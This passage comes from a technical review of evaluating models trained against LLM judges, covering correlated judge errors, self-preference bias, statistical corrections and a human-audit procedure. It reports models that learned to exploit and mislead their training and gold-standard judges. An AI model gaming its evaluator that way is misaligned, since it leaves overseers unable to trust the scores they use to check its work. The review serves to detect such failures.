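The researchers then trained three language models with these judges. Those trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received nearly perfect scores from the training judge but low scores from the gold-standard judge. A larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the decline in gold-standard scores. The models trained with reasoning judges received high scores from both.

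When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had earned high scores from the gold-standard judge partly by misleading it. The scores alone would have suggested a real improvement. One model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which answers are compared by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. It beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The models based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well on this benchmark, so success against one judge doesn't always transfer to another.

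The result depended on whether the training judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, models trained against those judges no longer scored highly with the gold-standard judge. A likely explanation is that a training judge that imitates another judge's reasoning inherits more of its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the imitator can also exploit the original.

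Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set didn't predict these outcomes. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 out of 100 for agreement. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, given grading guidelines written by the gold-standard judge, scored 89.7, but models trained with it still got declining scores from the gold-standard judge.

The gold-standard judge wasn't fully reserved by the definition used here, because its scores had shaped the training judge. A judge from another company can still expose a weak training judge, as the three-model panel did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. But a second judge's approval alone doesn't show whether the outputs are good or both judges are wrong.

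### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often strong judges fail together. Nine language models from seven developers labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and 100 people had labeled each pair. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority, then calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of judges is

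k / [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ].

Nine judges count as nine if their errors are independent (φ = 0) and as one if they always err together (φ = 1). The measured average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.7.

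Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

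Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. To test whether learning from preferences caused the correlation, the researchers trained some smaller judges on preferences, which slightly reduced it.

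These correlations can be translated into the terms of the filter example. If two judges each miss a share q of failures, and their misses have a correlation of φ, the reserved judge misses

q + φ(1 − q)

of the failures that the training judge missed. With q at 20%, that is 51% for a correlation of 0.39 and 65% for 0.56. The invented figure of 70% is therefore only slightly worse than what the newer judges' correlation would imply. The comparison is rough, because both studies counted every kind of error, not just missed failures. Neither tested outputs from a model trained on one of the judges, which could make the overlap larger or smaller.

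Other evaluations show that models often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% compared with 90.5%).

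Weighting judges by their error correlations might recover some independence. Gupta and Joshi found one study in which this kind of method helped and another in which it helped only a little. Neither study tested it in reinforcement learning.

### When a weaker judge is more useful

Judges with different levels of ability seem to share fewer errors. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of two frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models, compared with only 0.07 for a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. Adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

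A less accurate judge can therefore find more of the failures that a training judge missed. A reserved judge that misses 40% of failures, independently of the training judge's misses, would catch 12 of the 20 left by the filter, while the more accurate judge with overlapping misses would catch 6. But weak judges tend to raise more false alarms. With a specificity of 70%, this judge would flag more than 250 of the 855 faithful summaries, so someone would still have to check the flags to find the 12 failures.

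Independence doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges were right only about two thirds of the time on their own.

### Judges that favor related models

A reserved judge may resemble not only the other judge but also the system it tests. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, grading other models against each judge's own answers. When a graded model made the same mistake as the judge, the mistake counted as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

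The resemblance can also come from training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on text written by three powerful language models, then had the same models compare the students. The judges tended to favor students trained on text the judges had written. GPT-4 wrote many of the training examples for the MiniCheck faithfulness models. If a developer uses MiniCheck to train a summarizer and GPT-4 to test it, the two judges may share more errors than their different sizes and makers suggest.

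*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer more favorably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. Judges also favored answers from their own model family by about as much, but that figure includes each judge's preference for its own answer, so it doesn't show whether judges favored other models in their family.

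The evidence that judges favor models from their own family is mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no clear preference in any of three families after adjusting for the difficulty of each question and real differences in answer quality.

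Such adjustments matter because a judge may favor a related model whose answers are actually better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also discusses. Company names alone therefore don't prove whether a judge is biased or independent. How each model was trained is more informative, but developers often don't disclose it.

### Two metrics for training, others for testing

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, a model writes two similar summaries of each document, and the researchers rank them separately with two metrics, SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv. SBERTScore compares the meaning of each summary sentence with that of the closest source sentence, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. The researchers discard pairs for which the two rankings differ and train on the rest with direct preference optimization.

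Discarding disputed pairs removes many errors made by only one metric, but keeps those the metrics share. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs, but the share of remaining labels that are wrong can't be calculated from that rate alone. For example, the metrics would disagree on about 30% of pairs if each were independently wrong on 18%, and about 5% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. They could also disagree on 30% if each were wrong on 25% and their errors overlapped, but then about 14% of those labels would be wrong.

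The researchers tested the trained models with other metrics, including AlignScore and FactCC. They also asked GPT-4o-mini which summary was better overall. The table shows the results for news summaries, with the starting model's score first.

| Model | AlignScore | FactCC | GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 44.2% |
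| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 39.0% |

On Reddit posts, all four models scored higher on AlignScore and FactCC as well as on the two metrics used to choose the training pairs. This makes a real improvement in faithfulness more likely, especially for BART and GPT-J, whose scores rose most.

The test metrics are not fully independent, however. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained the final layer of SummaC-Conv on 10,000 artificial examples from the collection used to train FactCC. That layer has only about 50 weights, and the entailment model beneath it learned from other data, so this link may matter little. The metrics' similar designs may matter more. SummaC-Conv, SBERTScore and AlignScore all split the source into pieces and compare each piece with the summary, so they might all give too much credit to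 a summary that closely resembles one source sentence but changes a crucial detail.

AlignScore also influenced the results directly, because the researchers used it to choose how the models would generate their final summaries. They trained each model on two sets of pairs and reported whichever version had the better faithfulness result. For GPT-J on news articles, the two versions scored 75.8 and 70.9, so this choice accounts for almost 5 of the reported 16 points of improvement. For the other three models, the two versions differed by less than two points.

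Without human labels, the study can't show how many of the trained models' summaries are unfaithful, or whether either metric detects a smaller share of unfaithful summaries after training. The metrics also give different levels of faithfulness. After training, GPT-J's summaries of Reddit posts scored 93.8 on AlignScore but 46.0 on FactCC.

GPT-4o-mini was less closely related to the training metrics than AlignScore was. When asked to classify errors, it classified more summaries as correct after training, which supports the claim that faithfulness improved. But when it compared overall quality across both datasets, it chose the starting model in seven of eight cases, often because that model's summaries contained more detail. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore have come from leaving out detail.

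## Measuring the failure rate of a model trained on a judge

People can directly measure how often a trained system fails by checking a random sample of its outputs against their sources. The judge plays no part in this count, so it doesn't matter whether the system was trained on the judge's scores.

### Reading a random sample

If people find no failures in 300 outputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no failures. Most systems fail occasionally, so a team should plan for a sample that contains a few failures. For each number of failures the team might allow, the table gives the number of outputs people must read to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% will pass.

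| Failures allowed | Outputs to read | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The smallest test takes the least reading, but it usually rejects a system that fails half as often as the limit allows. The team has to choose a row before anyone starts reading. If it instead extends the sample to 473 whenever it finds one failure in the first 299 outputs, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%.

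The sample must include outputs that the judge accepted. Checking only the flagged ones reveals how many flags are false alarms, but it misses every false pass. A team can sample the two groups separately and combine the results. If the judge flags a share m of all outputs, and readers find that a share a of the flagged outputs and a share b of the accepted ones are unfaithful, then

failure rate = m·a + (1 − m)·b.

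In the worst of the invented training outcomes, the judge flagged 1% of the summaries while 10% were unfaithful. About 9.1% of the accepted summaries were unfaithful, so a reader who checked 300 of them would find about 27 failures. The flagged summaries hardly matter, since they can add at most one percentage point to the overall failure rate. If the system discards whatever the judge flags, users see only accepted outputs and the failure rate is b.

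### When the readers are wrong

Human readers also have a detection rate and a specificity. If they miss 20% of failures, finding none in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If they also wrongly mark 1% of faithful outputs as failures, a system with a true failure rate of 2% will appear to fail about 2.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the leniency they saw in human labels is systematic. They combined each of their five language models' sentence ratings using either the minimum, which fails a summary if any sentence fails, or the mean, which gives partial credit as a lenient annotator would. The human labels correlated more strongly with the mean for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the most accurate model's ratings correlated with the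 human labels at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum.

Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrong rating can flip the minimum while barely moving the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having an annotator label 492 sentences, and found that the models made too few errors to explain the result.

In HaluEval, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that carried a "faithful" label. An annotator reviewed 27 of these sentences and found 24 unfaithful. Roughly one in eight of the benchmark's "faithful" labels may therefore be wrong. An audit that wrongly passed outputs at that rate couldn't show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, however many outputs people read.

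Readers should therefore judge each sentence, and the team can apply the conjunctive rule afterward. Even a sentence may be too large a unit. Zhang and colleagues found that people were also lenient with single sentences, labeling some as faithful even though they contained an unsupported claim.

Readers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of systems that recommend items from a catalog, lists showing the verdict on its labeling form as a weakness. In an audit of a model trained on a judge, this bias would hide the false passes that readers are there to find.

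### Correcting the judge's count

Reading thousands of outputs takes a lot of work, so teams often try to correct a judge's count instead. They usually use the formula applied earlier to a reserved judge's count, (m + s − 1) / (d + s − 1), where m is the flagged share, d the detection rate and s the specificity. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

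Suppose the judge flags 6% of a trained model's outputs and has a specificity of 97%. With a detection rate of 80%, the corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 3.9%. But if the 80% was measured before training and the judge now catches only 30% of failures, the true rate is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.30 − 0.03), or 11.1%. A team that relied on the old detection rate would underestimate the failure rate by nearly two thirds.

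Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when failures are more common in the calibration set, the human-labeled outputs that provide d and s, than in the test set. A team can therefore collect extra failures to measure d more precisely. The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch a failure in either set, which Lee and colleagues consider realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. Training on the judge undermines this assumption even if the judge and prompt stay the same, because the model's failures change.

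The judge's detection rate must come from a fair sample of the final model's own failures. At a failure rate of 2%, finding 50 failures takes about 2,500 labels, and a measured detection rate of 30% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With those same labels, the team can estimate the failure rate directly at 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.6%, so it hardly needs to correct the judge's figure.

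Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than counting failures in the same number of human labels. In the simplest case, the judge is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful outputs and can score an unlimited number of them. It then needs an accuracy of about 85% if half of all outputs fail, 93% if 10% fail, and 98% if 2% fail. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for any failure rate. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on an easier benchmark.

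Using the same judge error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 4.8 | – |
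| Judge's count, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The correction made the error much larger because the judge was far better at grading one model than the other. The quantity J = d + s − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in d or s. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use.

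Neither model had trained on the judge's scores, so such differences can arise without any optimization. They can also go undetected. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was within the margin of error, but using the same error rates for both still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, even though the models were practically tied.

The formula also gives a negative failure rate when the judge flags so few outputs that m is less than 1 − s. In the audit of recommendation systems, this happened to three of the four corrected rates for a film catalog, where the judge's error rates were estimated from very few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, reports zero instead of a negative rate. Its model had a specificity of 91/94, so any raw rate below 3.2% becomes zero.

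A corrected failure rate of zero is not evidence that there are no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored software agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. Correcting the judge's count of zero cannot recover those defects, whatever error rates are assumed. Nor can it recover failures in summaries that the judge has already filtered.

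### Testing against a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a certain limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a test for this from a large set of judge verdicts and a small set of human labels. They first calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly at the limit. They then lower that share to allow for chance and for uncertainty in d and s. The system passes if the judge flags less than the lowered share.

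Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate. People label 1,000 outputs and find 50 failures, and the judge's verdicts on these outputs give a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%. At the limit, the judge would flag 8.75% of outputs. If it scores 10,000 outputs, the formula lowers the threshold to about 7.5% of outputs flagged, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.3%. A test using only the 1,000 human labels would have a threshold of about 3.9%, so adding this judge makes the test harder for a good system to pass without making the test any safer. A judge with a detection rate of 95% and a specificity of 99.5% would raise the failure-rate threshold to 4.4% and be worth using.

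Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which a judge improves on human labels alone. They also compare their test with an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates. The ideal version was much better at approving good systems, so most of the test's difficulty in approving them comes from having to measure those rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to reduce this difficulty by building limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. Those limits would also have to hold for the new outputs of a model trained on the judge.

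### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap scores with a few human labels in a way that doesn't require the judge's detection rate or specificity. Applied to a failure rate, the method has four steps:

1. Run the judge on a large random sample of the final system's outputs and record the share it flags.
2. Draw a smaller random sample of the same system's outputs and have people label them.
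3. Run the judge on the labeled outputs too, and subtract the share it flags from the share that people find unfaithful.
4. Add this difference to the flagged share from the large sample.

In symbols, the estimate is

f = m_N + (h − m_n),

where m_N is the flagged share of the N outputs in the large sample, m_n is the flagged share of the n labeled outputs, and h is the share of labeled outputs that people find unfaithful.

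For the summarizer whose reported failure rate fell to 1% while its true rate stayed at 10%, the judge flags 200 of 20,000 summaries. In a labeled sample of 1,000, people find 100 failures and the judge flags 10, a difference of 9 percentage points. Adding this difference to the judge's 1% gives an estimate of 10%.

The judge's bias cancels because it affects both samples equally. On average, m_N and m_n are the same whatever the judge gets wrong, which leaves the human failure rate. The method therefore works with a judge that was used in training, and even with one that accepts everything. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method uses predictions without treating them as the truth. MintAdjust, the correction for translation scores, had no human labels to use in this way.

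The labeled outputs must still be a random sample from the same system, because labels from an earlier checkpoint would correct for the judge's bias on that checkpoint's outputs. The judge must also be independent of the labels, so nobody may use them to tune its prompt or cutoff.

### Why a training judge saves few labels

A judge that no longer catches failures doesn't bias this estimate, but it doesn't make it much more precise either. The 95% margin of error is

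1.96 · √[ Var(human − judge)/n + Var(judge)/N ],

where "human" and "judge" are 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For the trained summarizer, the margin is 1.8 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 1.9, so the 20,000 judge verdicts have added almost nothing. Before training, when the judge caught 80% of failures, they would have cut the margin to 0.9 points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the truth, each human label can become worth at most

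1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, no matter how many outputs the judge scores. For pass-or-fail verdicts and random samples, no other unbiased method can do better. The table applies this limit to the invented training outcomes, again ignoring false alarms.

| Summarizer | True failure rate | Detection rate | Correlation | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 0.88 | 4.6 labels |
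| After, if both kinds of failure shrink equally | 1.25% | 80% | 0.89 | 5.0 labels |
| After, if the missed kind stays as common | 3% | 33% | 0.57 | 1.5 labels |
| After, if the missed kind spreads | 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.1 labels |

False alarms lower the limit further, especially when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of non-failures has a correlation of only 0.43 with the truth. Each human label used with this judge is then worth at most 1.2 human labels used alone.

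Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. For a summarizer that is faithful 98% of the time, this limit applies to any judge that is at most 98% accurate. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any gain. A judge that accepts everything would agree with readers on 98% of this summarizer's outputs but save no labels. In experiments with two public benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found larger gains only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They note that the gain could be larger for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do.

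*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied nearly the same method to older metrics and also reported small savings in human labels. In one test on news summaries, 100 human labels combined with the metric gave as precise an estimate as about 106 labels alone.

When the correlation is low, the basic method can even be less precise than the human labels alone, because it adds the judge's noise. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

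f = h + λ(m_N − m_n).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, so a judge that has stopped catching failures gets a weight close to zero. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. In Fiedler's own biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7), when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when J is low, whichever method a team uses.

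Estimating the weight can also reduce precision. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ is less precise than human labels alone unless the correlation exceeds a minimum that depends on the number of labels, n. For normally distributed data, this minimum is 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. Pass-or-fail verdicts aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide for a failure rate.

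The margin-of-error formula doesn't work when a sample contains no failures. If people find no failures in 300 outputs and the judge flags nothing, both variances are zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce no failures in a sample of 300 about 22% of the time. When the sample contains no failures, the team should instead report the 1% upper bound from the human labels.

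To save labels, some teams may want to pick outputs that look suspicious, or use the first results to choose what people read next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluating AI with these methods assumes a fixed sampling plan, although newer versions allow the plan to depend on earlier labels. A team that departs from random sampling needs one of those newer versions.

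### How a reserved judge gets used up

Teams rarely put a reserved judge into the reward by accident, but they often make it less independent by using its scores to choose a checkpoint, the summarizer's prompt or the cutoff for a filter. Each choice favors whichever version the judge overrates.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 4%. The reserved judge catches 80% of failures on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between checkpoints. If it raises no false alarms, it should flag about 3.2% of summaries. If the team tests each checkpoint on 1,000 summaries and picks the one with the fewest flags, that checkpoint's flag rate will average about 2.1% on those summaries and about 3.1% on summaries of fresh documents.

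Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh documents removes most of the inflation from a single choice, because most of it was sampling error. The last tenth of a point remains because the team has picked a checkpoint whose failures this judge is slightly worse at catching. That part can grow over many rounds of choosing, adjusting and retraining, much as it would if the judge's score were the reward.

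*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* offers a way to reuse a test set safely. Its simulation first shows how ordinary reuse can overstate accuracy. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets and builds a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier appears to be more than 63% accurate on the test set because that set was also used to choose the attributes.

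The proposed remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the test set. The analyst requests a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the training and test results are close, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals very little about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the test result with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. A second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of warnings.

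Both algorithms limit sampling error, keeping the reported result close to what the analyst would find with unlimited examples of the same kind. If the analyst measures the share of outputs that a judge flags, this guarantee applies to that share and not to the failure rate, because the algorithms don't correct the judge's systematic errors.

A reusable set of human labels would solve this for a classifier, because the correct answers to its test examples don't change between versions. It works less well for a summarizer. Each new checkpoint writes new summaries that people have to read, so a team can reuse the source documents but not most of the labels.

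### A testing procedure

A team that has trained a system on a judge can measure its failure rate as follows:

1. **Record every use of each judge.** The record should cover rewards, preference pairs, data filtering, reranking and checkpoint choice, along with any prompts or cutoffs that the team adjusted after seeing scores. It should also note whether one judge learned from another's labels.
2. **Freeze the system.** This includes the model's weights, its prompt, its sampling settings and any filter or reranker that runs before users see the output.
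3. **Draw new inputs.** They should be a random sample of the documents the system will actually handle, and nobody should have used them during development.
4. **Fix the plan.** The team decides how many outputs people will read, how many failures it will allow and what counts as a failure.
5. **Have people label a random sample of accepted outputs.** They check each sentence against the source without seeing the judge's verdict. If the judge flags more than a few outputs, they also label a random sample of those.
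6. **Report the upper bound on the failure rate** beside the average length, the share of copied words and the refusal rate, for both the starting model and the trained one.

Suppose the judge flags 0.3% of 20,000 new summaries, and readers find 24 failures in a sample of 1,200 accepted ones. The estimated failure rate among accepted summaries is 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.8%. Counting every flagged summary as unfaithful gives an upper bound of about 3.1% for all summaries, compared with an estimate of 0.3% from the judge's flags alone.

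The figures in the last step help readers interpret the bound. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the training method with the lowest error rate produced a model that refused four questions in five. If the summarizer's outputs are half as long as when training began, the bound may be as low as 3.1% because it now writes less. If the team then changes the prompt to get longer summaries, it has a new system and needs new labels.
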